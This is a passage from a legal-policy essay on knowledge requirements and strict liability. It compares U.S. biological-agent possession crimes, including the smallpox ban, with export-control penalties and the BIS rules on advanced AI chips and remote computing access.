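| Section 175b, barred persons | Listed agents and toxins | Belonging to a barred group | No | Up to 10 years |
| Section 175b, unregistered holders | Listed agents and toxins | Lacking a required registration | No | Up to 5 years |
| Section 175c | Smallpox virus and certain derivatives | Lacking federal authority | No | 25 years to life |

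Congress passed Section 175, the oldest of these laws, in 1990 to carry out the Biological Weapons Convention, and stated that it did not intend to restrict peaceful research. At first the section punished possession only when the holder wanted the agent for use as a weapon, an offense that still carries up to life in prison. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory worker in Ohio, ordered plague bacteria by post from a culture collection. Having the bacteria was not in itself a federal crime, so the government convicted him of wire fraud instead, because he had lied to get them.

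In 2001 Congress added section 175(b), which the Congressional Research Service's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* describes as a broader prohibition. Prosecutors no longer need to show that anyone planned an attack and can instead compare what the holder has with what a peaceful purpose would reasonably require. A collector who keeps a lethal culture only out of curiosity could therefore be guilty.

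Under section 176 of the U.S. Code, the government can also act against the material itself. It can obtain a warrant to seize an agent that has no apparent peaceful justification, and in an emergency it can seize and destroy the agent without a warrant. If the holder contests the forfeiture, it is up to them to raise the defence that the agent was for a peaceful purpose and in a reasonable quantity. Officials can therefore seize a suspicious culture before its purpose is settled.

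Section 175b applies regardless of the holder's purpose. The government lists *select agents*, which are organisms and toxins that could severely threaten public health, and anyone who wants to hold one must generally register first. Some people may not hold these agents at all, including fugitives, people with serious criminal convictions and members of terrorist organisations. The law punishes a barred person who "knowingly violates" this ban. In *Rehaif v. United States* (2019), the Supreme Court read those words in a similar gun law as requiring proof that the holder knew he belonged to a barred group, and the same requirement probably applies here.

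Suppliers face a lower standard of fault. A laboratory that transfers a select agent is guilty if it knew, or had "reasonable cause to believe", that the recipient was unregistered. As written, this rule is stricter than the EAR's test for a chip exporter, which depends on what the exporter was actually aware of. It is also easier to justify, because a supplier can ask to see the registration.

Controls that depend on lists can fail for clerical reasons. From 2005, section 175b identified its listed agents by citing two numbered sections of the health regulations, but ricin, a plant toxin, was listed in a third section. A federal judge in Georgia dismissed a charge of possessing ricin for that reason in 2018, and in 2019 Congress changed the reference to cover the whole part of the regulations. Section 175(b) does not have this weakness because it does not depend on a list.

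### Eighty-five percent of a virus

Section 175c, which Congress passed in 2004, forbids anyone to knowingly make, acquire, possess, transfer or use variola virus, which causes smallpox. The only exception is for conduct by, or under the authority of, the Secretary of Health and Human Services. A private laboratory can't qualify for the exception just by showing that its work is medical and its freezer is secure. Using the virus or threatening to use it carries a sentence of at least 30 years, and the sentence is life if anyone dies.

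The smallpox ban applies whatever the holder's purpose, but only to someone who possesses the virus "knowingly". In 2014, workers clearing out a government laboratory near Washington found vials labelled as smallpox virus, apparently decades old, in a cold-storage room. Whoever had been in charge of that room would not have broken the ban if they didn't know the vials were there.

Defining the virus was harder. Congress covered any virus that can cause human smallpox, and also any derivative of variola major, the deadlier form, that contains more than 85 percent of the gene sequence of either form. The threshold worried scientists because vaccinia, the virus used to make smallpox vaccine, is a close relative. The Department of Justice's *Scope of the Definition of “Variola Virus”* (2008) records that experts disagreed on how to measure the overlap, and that by at least one method vaccinia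 and its relatives might exceed 85 percent. In 2006, a federal advisory board on biosecurity had recommended repealing the section, arguing that sequence similarity alone couldn't meaningfully define an agent.

The Department based its reading on the word "derivative" rather than on the percentage. In its view, the word covers only viruses that people have made from variola major or its components, not natural relatives, even one later found to have evolved from it. It pointed out that Congress had banned "producing" and "engineering" the virus, which suggests laboratory work, and that the broader reading could make it a crime for doctors to give patients the smallpox vaccine. It also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in favour of the accused.

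On this reading, a derivative must descend from variola as well as resemble it. A test of similarity alone could cover the vaccine, while a test of ancestry alone could cover a harmless laboratory fragment that retains almost nothing of the original virus. A rule on modified AI models has to use one or both of these tests. The opinion does not bind the courts, however, and the Department admitted that the broader reading was not unreasonable. The knowledge requirement protected researchers better. The Department noted that nobody had identified any virus as a natural descendant of variola, so nobody could knowingly possess one.

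### Why smallpox and not anthrax

Before 2004, unregistered possession of smallpox virus carried at most five years in prison. The Department of Justice told Congress that this penalty didn't reflect the danger and asked for a "zero-tolerance policy". Congress gave its reasons in findings printed with section 175c in the U.S. Code. The virus is contagious and sometimes fatal, and might appeal to terrorists. The last American case was in 1949 and the last natural case anywhere was in Somalia in 1977. Two official repositories, in the United States and Russia according to the Department's opinion, keep the virus for research. Congress concluded that no private person or company has a legitimate reason to hold it without explicit government authorisation.

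Extreme harm cannot be the whole explanation. American health officials put anthrax and botulinum toxin in the same top category of bioterrorism threats as smallpox, yet both stayed under the registration system. Veterinary laboratories work with anthrax, and doctors inject dilute botulinum toxin to relax muscles and smooth wrinkles. The law that banned smallpox virus also banned shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, nuclear weapons and dirty bombs. One such missile might bring down an airliner, but a smallpox epidemic would be far worse. Ordinary people and businesses have no use for any of the four banned items.

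The finding about legitimate reasons is a little circular, since a company developing a smallpox drug would have an excellent reason to want the virus. A flat ban was tolerable because there are so few such companies that one government department can consider each of them. If thousands of hospitals needed the virus, the Secretary would have to run a system much like the registration system in section 175b.

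Eradication also removed most innocent encounters with smallpox virus. Anthrax lives in soil, and sections 175(b) and 175b both exclude agents in their natural environment, so a farmer doesn't commit a crime by owning an infected field. Section 175c has no such exclusion, but one is hardly necessary because smallpox no longer occurs in nature. Apart from the occasional forgotten vial, anyone who has the virus obtained it deliberately.

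The 25-year prison sentence is probably the least important part of the ban, because a person willing to start an epidemic is unlikely to be deterred by 25 years if five had not been enough. More usefully, the ban lets police who find the virus in a private freezer make an arrest without working out what its owner meant to do, though the registration offence already allowed that.

Advanced AI chips do not meet most of these conditions, since businesses of every kind use them and no department could examine every holder's case from scratch. The weights of a general-purpose model don't meet them either, because a model that might help a poisoner can also write software and answer homework questions. A model trained specifically to design pathogens would be a closer match. It would have few legitimate holders and no everyday use, and a government could ban private possession of it with little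 burden on anyone else, provided it could define the model more clearly than Congress defined the virus.

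## Export fines that need no proof of knowledge

The American possession crimes described so far do not apply to people who did not know what they had, but BIS's civil fines for unlicensed exports often do. The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section for the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 makes it a crime to wilfully violate the controls. Offenders face up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, and must forfeit the proceeds. Under the civil provisions, BIS can impose a fine for each violation, revoke the violator's licences and bar it from exporting controlled items. These provisions mention blame only as something BIS may consider when it sets the amount of the fine.

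Congress capped the civil fine at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Inflation adjustments had raised the fixed sum to $374,474 by January 2025, according to BIS's *Penalties*. The sum stayed the same in 2026 because a lapse in government funding left a gap in the price data, according to the White House budget office's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*.

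Some civil violations do require proof of knowledge. The Act forbids anyone to transport, store or finance an item "with knowledge" that a violation has occurred or is about to occur, so BIS must prove that knowledge to fine someone under that provision. It must also prove knowledge for violations of end-use controls. Strict liability therefore matters most for controls on listed items and destinations.

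### Three signal generators

In August 1985 Iran Air ordered three signal generators, which engineers use to test aircraft communications equipment, from a company called Fluke Germany. The order asked Fluke to deliver them to Frankfurt airport "for reforwarding to Tehran Iran", as Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg recounted in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Fluke Germany got the generators from the American manufacturer through its Dutch affiliate. The invoices between the Fluke companies carried a warning that the goods were licensed only for Germany, but Iran Air's invoice did not. A few days after collecting the generators, the airline shipped them to Iran, although apparently nobody had the American licence this required.

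Five years later the Commerce Department charged Iran Air with causing an unlicensed re-export. It seems to have taken no action against any Fluke company, though Fluke Germany had accepted an order with Tehran written on it. An administrative law judge in the department dismissed the charge because he read the statute as penalising only knowing violations. The acting Under Secretary in charge of export controls told him he had misread the law and sent the case back. The judge dismissed it again, adding that even on the Under Secretary's reading the mistakes deserved "no more than a warning". After a third round the Under Secretary himself imposed a $100,000 fine, then the maximum. He also suspended Iran Air's export privileges for two years, or three months if it paid promptly.

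The judge didn't say what Iran Air had failed to realise. The airline might not have known that the generators were American, or it might have known that but not that this model needed a licence, since lower models apparently didn't. Under the reasoning in *Staples* and *International Minerals*, a mistake about the generators' origin would probably be an excuse and a mistake about the licence would not, whereas under strict liability neither is an excuse.

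The appeals court agreed with the Under Secretary about liability. The statute then in force, passed in 1979, had a subsection headed "In general" that punished knowing violations, and the next subsection punished wilful ones more severely. A third subsection provided for civil penalties and did not mention knowledge. Iran Air argued that the heading "In general" extended the knowledge requirement to civil penalties. Ginsburg found no clear answer in the text or its history, so she applied the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Chevron*, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that it administered. She thought the department's reading was reasonable because Congress often combines crimes that require fault with civil penalties that don't, as it did for coal-mine safety, and because it had let the department define violations by regulation. The department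 had deleted the word "knowingly" from the relevant regulation in 1980.

The court nonetheless threw out the penalty, because the Under Secretary had given no reason for choosing the maximum. The administrative law judge had treated the errors as inadvertent, and nothing in the record suggested that the shipment had put national security in special danger. The department had also waited five years before acting against Iran Air, and it had not pursued the Fluke companies. Iran Air had still broken the law, but the department now had to explain any penalty in light of those facts.

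### Fifteen million parcels a day

In *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022), the same court later allowed strict liability for a company that only carries the goods. FedEx delivers about 15 million packages a day, according to Judge Patricia Millett's opinion, and no carrier could open that many.

In 2011 BIS accused FedEx of aiding six unlicensed exports, and FedEx settled for $370,000. In 2017 BIS accused it of aiding 53 more. Two of the recipients had been on the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, for years. One was a French company that BIS had linked to Iran's military capability, and the other was a Pakistani nuclear research institute. FedEx settled again, this time for $500,000, about $9,400 per alleged violation, and agreed to outside audits.

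FedEx then sued, arguing that nobody can aid a violation without knowing about it. People usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, but the 2018 export statute exempts BIS's work from that kind of review. FedEx therefore had to show that BIS had plainly defied the statute, a challenge that the court called "essentially a Hail Mary pass".

The challenge failed. Millett noted that Congress had required wilfulness for criminal penalties but no particular state of mind for civil aiding. *Iran Air* had already allowed strict liability for "causing" a violation, a word that appears in the same list as "aiding". She also gave the government extra latitude because the case concerned national security.

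FedEx's case was weaker on the facts than in principle. BIS alleged that the company's software flagged a listed recipient only if the name matched exactly, even when the address was identical or nearly so. FedEx could have fixed that without opening any parcels. But the rule also covers a parcel with an innocent-looking recipient and a false description of its contents. Steptoe's *Shipping Carrier Sent Packing as Court Rejects Challenge* reports that the trial judge had defended the rule by calling carriers "repeat players with the institutional knowledge and scale to navigate the EAR". That is a good reason to expect careful screening from them, but a weaker reason to fine them for a parcel that careful screening would have missed. The threat of a fine may still push carriers to develop better checks. A due-diligence defence would protect carriers that screened carefully, but it would also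 lead to long arguments about how much screening is enough.

### After *Chevron*

In 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, holding that under the APA courts may not defer to an agency just because a statute is ambiguous. The ruling undercuts the reasoning in *Iran Air*, where the court found the statute unclear and deferred to the department's reading.

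The holding in *Iran Air* is more secure than its reasoning, because the Supreme Court said in *Loper Bright* that the holdings of earlier decisions that relied on *Chevron* remain precedents. But the court in *Iran Air* was interpreting the 1979 statute, which Congress has since replaced, so an exporter could ask a court to interpret the 2018 Act afresh.

Even if a court read the statute afresh, BIS would probably still win against the company that did the exporting. The 2018 Act has no general subsection on knowing violations that an exporter could cite to argue for a knowledge requirement. It declares violations unlawful, makes the wilful ones crimes, and allows a civil fine for each violation. Congress also kept the existing regulations in force, 25 years after *Iran Air* had upheld the strict interpretation. In that case, Judge Silberman pointed out that the government had admitted it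 could not have penalised an unknowing violator without its regulation. That admission weakens BIS's position much less now, because Congress put the main prohibitions, including the one on causing or aiding a violation, into the 2018 Act itself. *Loper Bright* interpreted the APA, so it may not help a company that can't sue BIS under the APA.

Strict liability for helping someone else break the rules has a weaker legal basis. In *Amazon Services LLC v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2024), the appeals court that had ruled against FedEx considered a $1 million fine against Amazon. Overseas sellers had shipped meat products from China and lime leaves from Thailand to Amazon's American warehouses, in breach of import rules. The department said that Amazon had aided the imports and that its knowledge was irrelevant. Chief Judge Srinivasan disagreed. He relied on *Twitter v. Taamneh*,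 a 2023 case about terrorists' use of social media, in which the Supreme Court described aiding and abetting as conscious, culpable participation in someone else's wrongdoing. Amazon had only provided a routine storage and delivery service, and there was no sign that it knew about the violations.

Srinivasan distinguished the FedEx case rather than rejecting it. FedEx had faced a much harder standard of review, the court had decided FedEx's case before *Twitter*, and export controls are more closely tied to national security than rules about lime leaves. But one of Millett's arguments is now much weaker. She had found no settled common-law rule about what a helper must know, but the Supreme Court has since described a core requirement that goes back centuries.

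The ban on transporting or financing goods "with knowledge" of a violation may also help carriers. Millett took it as evidence that Congress knew how to require knowledge when it wanted to. But the ban could also suggest the opposite, because Congress would have had little reason to specify knowledge for a company that transports or forwards goods if that company were already strictly liable for aiding the same violation. The ban would still have some use under Millett's reading, since it also covers people who deal with an item after a violation. Even so, another appeals court could reasonably side with the carriers. A company that exports listed chips itself is therefore more exposed to strict liability than a freight firm or bank that unknowingly helps it.

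### Reason to know

Sanctions law has a standard between knowledge and strict liability. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) bans exports to Iran, including exports to someone in another country if the exporter knows or has "reason to know" that the goods are meant specifically for Iran.

OFAC applied the rule to Epsilon Electronics, a California wholesaler of car stereos and video players. Epsilon had sent 39 shipments, worth a total of about $3.4 million, to a Dubai distributor called Asra. As Judge Griffith explained in *Epsilon Electronics, Inc. v. United States Department of the Treasury* (2017), Asra boasted on its website of its success in the Iranian market and listed only dealers in Iran. It also posted photographs from trade shows in Iranian cities, and some of the same photographs appeared on Epsilon's website. Epsilon denied knowing that its products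 were going to Iran, but OFAC fined it $4,073,000.

OFAC had no direct evidence that any of the 39 shipments had reached Iran, and the court held that it didn't need any. An exporter breaks the rule by sending goods with reason to know they are meant for Iran. Griffith compared this to mailing your brother a birthday card. You can truthfully say you have sent it to him before it arrives.

A standard based on what someone should have known could become strict liability in practice if an agency could always find some clue in hindsight. OFAC accepts a broad range of evidence, including the parties' past dealings and general knowledge of the industry, according to guidance quoted in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's earlier ruling in *Epsilon*. The appeals court did impose a limit. It upheld liability for Epsilon's first 34 shipments but sent the last five back because OFAC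 hadn't explained why it gave no weight to emails between the company and an Asra manager from the period of those five shipments. In the emails, the manager discussed opening a shop in Dubai, worried about whether the products could stand the heat there, and expected customers from Africa and Central Asia. Hughes Hubbard's *D.C. Circuit Affirms OFAC’s Broad Enforcement Authority on Exports to Iran* (2017) describes how the court also returned the whole penalty for recalculation. The case ended in a settlement in 2018.

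Those emails might have cleared Epsilon of five violations under the "reason to know" standard, whereas under strict liability they could only have affected the size of the fine. The standard therefore protects an exporter whose distributor has given it good grounds to believe the goods won't be re-exported, but not one that ignores its distributor's website. It also suits trade through middlemen, because the government doesn't have to trace each shipment onward from Dubai.

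### Blame and the size of the fine

BIS considers blame when it decides how to respond to a violation. Its penalty guidelines, as Millett quoted them in 2022, list wilfulness, recklessness, a pattern of violations and prior notice that the conduct was illegal among the aggravating factors. BIS also acknowledges in the guidelines that many apparent violations come from carelessness or a good-faith misreading of the rules. If such a case had no aggravating factors, BIS could often close it with a warning letter or a no-action letter, which is close to what the administrative law judge had wanted for Iran Air. BIS revised the guidelines in 2024 to tie penalties more directly to the value of the transaction.

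In February 2026, BIS (2026) announced its second-largest penalty ever, against Applied Materials, a Californian maker of equipment for chip factories, and its South Korean subsidiary. The company had made 56 shipments, worth about $126 million, to SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker that had been on the Entity List since December 2020. According to TrendForce, citing Reuters, Applied Materials had sent chipmaking machines called ion implanters to South Korea for assembly and then on to China without the required licences.

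Applied Materials (2026) attributed the shipments to a misunderstanding of how the regulations applied. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement With Applied Materials* (2026) quotes BIS's position that assembly and testing abroad do not make an American product foreign if they add few or no foreign parts. Customs law often gives a product a new origin after enough work in another country, so a company could make this mistake honestly. But an honest mistake would not have been a defence, and Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252.5 million, twice the value of the shipments and the most the law allowed. It also agreed to audits and to a three-year export ban, which BIS suspended on condition that the company keeps to the settlement.

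Most companies that settle pay less than the maximum, often much less, according to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*. Exyte, another company in the semiconductor business, reported its own violations and paid $1.5 million when the maximum was more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026). A maximum fine is hard to explain as the penalty for an innocent misreading of the rules, unless BIS gave great weight to the number of shipments or to the customer. The Justice Department closed its own investigation of Applied Materials without taking action. Prosecutors would have had to prove wilfulness beyond reasonable doubt, so their decision is consistent with either an honest mistake or wilfulness that they suspected but could not prove.

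A civil case can cost a large company more than a criminal one. Even if prosecutors had won a conviction for each of the 56 shipments, the Act's criminal fines would have totaled at most $56 million, though the company would also have had to forfeit the proceeds. BIS wants to be able to impose larger fines, and David Peters, a senior official there, has called the current maximums insufficient, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*.

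Fines of this size weaken the usual defence of strict civil liability, which is that the penalties are modest. The argument that exporters chose a regulated trade and can hire lawyers still applies, and a fine does not put anyone in prison. But the maximum fine depends on the value of the goods, so an honest mistake over a $126 million order exposes a company to the same maximum as a deliberate violation. BIS largely decides whether the company pays that much. Iran Air got its penalty thrown out by fighting the case to an appeals court, whereas FedEx gave up its right to court review in both of its settlements.

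## Advanced chips sold abroad: listed hardware and the seller's knowledge

A company that exports AI chips can calculate whether they are on the US control list. Whether it needs a licence may also depend on what it knows about the buyer and, since November 2026, about the buyer's customers. BIS has changed how it combines these tests several times since 2022, often because manufacturers or buyers had found a way around the previous rule.

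### Measuring a chip

BIS's list entry for AI chips, 3A090, uses total processing performance (TPP) and *performance density*. TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The H100 measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density is a little over 19.

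The upper tier of the entry covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The original entry, from October 2022, combined computing power with the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, so Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China with slower connections. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped connection speed and added density. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that the density test was meant to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". Density stays the same when a manufacturer divides a chip into smaller ones. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of just under 4,000, below the main limit, but its density would still be 19, so it would still be covered. The manufacturer would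 have to divide the H100 into ten pieces to get each one below 1,600.

Whether 3A090 covers a chip can depend on the maker's purpose, but not on the buyer's. A chip with a TPP below 4,800 is exempt if its maker did not design or market it for data centres. Suppose two chips each have a TPP of 3,000 and a density of 7.5, and one is sold for data centres and the other for gaming computers. Only the data-centre chip is on the list, even if somebody plans to fill a warehouse with the gaming chips. At a TPP of 4,800 or above, a chip is listed whatever its maker's purpose, so the entry covers Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card with a TPP of about 5,300.

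Some listed chips can still qualify for a licence exception because of their purpose. According to Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024), an exporter using the exception for chips that aren't used in data centres must notify BIS and wait 25 days if the destination is China, but doesn't have to give notice for many other restricted destinations.

A chip maker's purpose is much easier to check than a buyer's because the maker has to advertise. But the maker can easily fake that purpose by changing the advertisements, so it makes sense that BIS relies on the maker's purpose only for weaker chips.

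### Chips presumed to be on the list

A foundry, which makes chips that other companies design, may not know what the finished processor will be. It may make only one piece of silicon, which a packaging company later joins to others. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights found silicon made by TSMC inside an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese company that TSMC had been legally barred from supplying since 2020.

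In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reversed the default for foundries and packaging companies exporting advanced logic chips, roughly those made with a 16-nanometre process or better. BIS now presumes that such a chip falls in the upper tier of 3A090 and that its designer meant it for data centres. The exporter can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved the designer or the designer meets its criteria for an "authorized" designer. Otherwise, a trusted foundry or packaging company can attest that the finished chip is too small to be a powerful AI processor, generally because it has fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in the H100.

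The foundry has to establish what the chip is before exporting it without a licence. This determines whether the controls cover the chip, not whether the foundry is at fault, although it resembles a reversed burden of proof. A company that makes or packages chips is well placed to count transistors, and asking it to do so is much more reasonable than asking it to prove what its customer intended.

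The November 2026 rule depends less on the chip than on who designed it. National Law Review reports that foundries can no longer use some of the attestations for designers based in or owned from countries where these chips need a licence. The designer must generally be approved or authorised. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) predicts immediate disruption for designers in Israel, who cannot qualify as authorised and so need BIS to have approved them already. A foundry could therefore be unable to ship an Israeli company's chip even if both the chip and the company's plans for it are harmless.

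### The H20 and the H200

Since October 2022, exporting listed chips to China has required a licence, whoever the buyer is. The 2023 rule extended the requirement to some forty other countries, including Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates. According to Mondaq, BIS would apply a presumption of refusal to applications for China, but a presumption of approval to those for places outside the arms-embargoed group, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in an embargoed country or Macau.

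Nvidia then designed the H20 for the Chinese market. The lower tier of the 2023 entry begins at a TPP of 2,400 for chips of modest density and at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, so it falls just below the 2,400 TPP limit and the 3.2 density limit. Honest exporters can use published thresholds to check whether a chip is controlled, but manufacturers can also use them to design chips that fall just below the limits.

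BIS answered with a notice letter in April 2025. Nvidia disclosed that it now needed a licence to send China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or connection speed. The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. BIS did not have to show that Nvidia knew of such a project or that any particular customer planned one. Nvidia expected the letter to cost it up to $5.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments, and AMD disclosed a similar requirement for its MI308 chip. But that summer the government agreed to license H20 sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

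BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) went further in January, replacing the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for some much stronger chips going to China or Macau. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X meet both limits. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20, whose export BIS had stopped nine months earlier.

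The exporter must certify that American customers won't face shortages and that the computing power it ships to China in any one product won't exceed half of what it ships to US customers. The Chinese buyer must have procedures for checking its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips. Most of these conditions concern quantities and procedures that an official can check, and few require a judgement about what the buyer intends. The H200 stayed on the list throughout these changes. The government changed only how it would decide applications, which item-bound scope doesn't determine.

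### Section 744.24, step by step

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips, while Chinese firms, which could not buy the chips, appeared to be free to rent time on them there. Section 744.24, the main provision of the November 2026 rule, targets this practice.

A supplier that sells 2,000 H100s to a data centre in Norway, for example, needs a licence under this section if it has knowledge that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The test applies to what the supplier knows at the time of the transaction, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). Jones Day's *United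 States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the usual EAR definition of knowledge applies.

The threshold, equal to roughly 750 H100s, applies to the computing power available to restricted companies, not the size of the data centre. If the Norwegian data centre rents 500 of its chips to a Chinese carmaker, it provides 7.9 million TPP and stays under the limit. If it rents out 800, it provides more than 12.6 million and exceeds the limit. It would reach the limit with about 333 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each.

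Two law firms describe the threshold differently. WilmerHale writes that BIS counts the access that restricted "companies" receive, which suggests a combined total, whereas Katten writes of computing power supplied to "a" restricted company. If BIS counted each customer separately, the data centre could expand and rent 700 H100s to each of ten Chinese companies without a licence. That would defeat much of the rule's purpose, so a combined total is the more sensible reading.

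An operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing its chips between linked sites. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the capacity of *linked data centres*, meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If the carmaker uses 500 chips in Norway and 300 at a linked site in Sweden, BIS counts 800.

The rule also covers computing power that someone else uses "for" a restricted company. According to BIS's preamble, as Holland & Knight quote it, this includes use by a customer from an unrestricted country that is training models for a restricted company or "providing SI models" to one. (SI stands for super intelligence, the administration's current term for AI.) If a Norwegian start-up rents 800 chips, trains a model and supplies it to the Chinese carmaker, the data centre may have exceeded the limit even if it has no Chinese customers.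 Many software companies sell to a Chinese firm's overseas subsidiary, so this part of the rule could apply widely.

The supplier therefore has to ask what checks the data centre makes on its customers, including who owns or controls them. Katten, Holland & Knight and WilmerHale think BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use if the data centre can't or won't answer adequately. Jones Day and National Law Review describe an inadequate answer or a refusal as a warning sign. In most cases the two readings lead to the same result, because the supplier can't safely ship under either. They could differ if the supplier learned from an independent audit that the data centre had no restricted customers. The audit could resolve a warning sign, but it would help against a presumption only if BIS allowed suppliers to rebut it.

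### Duties after delivery

Suppose the supplier makes its enquiries, gets satisfactory answers and ships the 2,000 chips to Norway without a licence. The supplier must tell the data centre that a later switch to restricted use will need BIS's permission. A year later the data centre rents 800 of the chips to the Chinese carmaker. The chips stay in their racks, but BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, so the data centre now needs a licence.

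This duty falls on whoever has the hardware, even an operator that played no part in importing it. WilmerHale point out that there is no exception for data centres abroad run by American companies. The usual *de minimis* rule, which exempts many foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American parts, doesn't apply, so a foreign server with listed American chips remains covered.

Data centres that were already over the limit when the rule took effect on 19 November 2026 have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. If they don't, they "face future export restrictions", in the rule's words. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not say which prohibition these licences would lift. If a data centre received all its chips years ago and changes nothing, it is hard to say what it would be exporting or transferring.

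The rule's main exception depends on purpose. No licence is needed if the computing power goes only to a commercial recommender system, which BIS defines, as quoted by Holland & Knight, as a tool "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. The supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS. A video company that uses a cluster to rank clips during the day and train a chatbot at night doesn't qualify, and nor does a shop whose system also writes the product descriptions. The word "exclusively" makes the test easier to apply, because an inspector who finds any other use doesn't have to decide which use was the main one. However, an operator can switch a chip from ranking videos to training a chatbot in minutes, so an inspection is weak evidence of how the chip will be used the following week.

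### Five countries where the use doesn't matter

For Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, BIS required a licence for the chips themselves, regardless of their use, in addition to applying section 744.24. A Brazilian hospital that wants a server with listed chips to read X-rays generally needs a licence, even if everyone involved is certain that no Chinese company will use the server.

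The hospital can still apply, and BIS will consider its case individually. But according to National Law Review, BIS will also consider how effective the country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement. The hospital has little control over either. BIS exempts American-owned recipients and requires only monthly reports from their suppliers, so it is using nationality as a rough substitute for trustworthiness. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates as newly controlled, with an exception for preapproved entities. But BIS names only the five destinations in its summary, and exports to the Emirates already needed licences under the 2023 rule.

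BIS has also threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against governments that tolerate evasion. Malaysia has begun to respond. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

### What smuggling shows about knowledge tests

Nobody knows how many chips reach China illegally. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand did so in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If the chips were all comparable to H100s, 10,000 would be enough for 13 clusters at the November threshold, and 140,000 would be enough for more than 180. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of restricted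 Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the government tightened controls on the H20.

American prosecutors brought several large cases in 2025 and 2026. Except for the guilty pleas in Texas, the table lists what prosecutors alleged when they announced the charges.

| Announced | Conduct | Main charges | Mental state required |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, California | Two people sent H100s and other chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia | Violating the 2018 export statute | Wilfulness |
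| November 2025, Florida | Four people used a sham property company and sent 400 A100s through Malaysia and Thailand | Conspiracy, export violations and smuggling | Wilfulness for the export counts; fraud or knowledge for smuggling |
| December 2025, Texas | A company and its owner pleaded guilty over at least $160 million in H100s and H200s exported or meant for export | Smuggling and unlawful export | Fraud or knowledge for smuggling; wilfulness for the export offence |
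| March 2026, New York | A co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others diverted servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia that had bought about $2.5 billion worth | Conspiracy to break the export statute and to smuggle | An agreement to commit those offences |

Proving a guilty mind does not seem to be the main obstacle in cases like these. In a prosecution connected with the Texas case, the government alleged that workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. In New York it alleged that the conspirators had set up thousands of dummy servers to fool people who came to inspect the real ones. People who go to that much trouble usually leave good evidence that they knew the shipments were illegal. But prosecutors choose cases in which they have such evidence, so nobody can tell from these cases how many smugglers escaped because it was missing.

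The knowledge test is weaker further up the supply chain. A manufacturer that sells to a plausible distributor in Malaysia may have no idea that the servers will go on to China. It then needs no licence under an end-use control, and the government may not hear of the sale until the chips have disappeared. The best argument for the five-country rule is that, with a destination licence, an official sees the sale before the chips leave, whatever the manufacturer believes.

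A distributor that deceives its supplier can tell the same lie on an application for a destination licence, and dummy servers can fool a government inspector as well as a private one. The licence helps most if officials know something the seller doesn't, such as intelligence about the distributor, or if they later count the chips on site; otherwise it mainly delays honest buyers.

### Objections from industry

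Lawyers for data centres and their suppliers doubt that companies can find out what BIS expects them to know. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that companies may need to learn about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to the information. A cloud provider can see that a start-up is using 800 chips, but it may have no right to know who the start-up is training a model for. BIS still requires the supplier to ask, and puts the burden on data centres that won't answer. That should change future contracts, but it does little to help an operator in the third year of a five-year contract.

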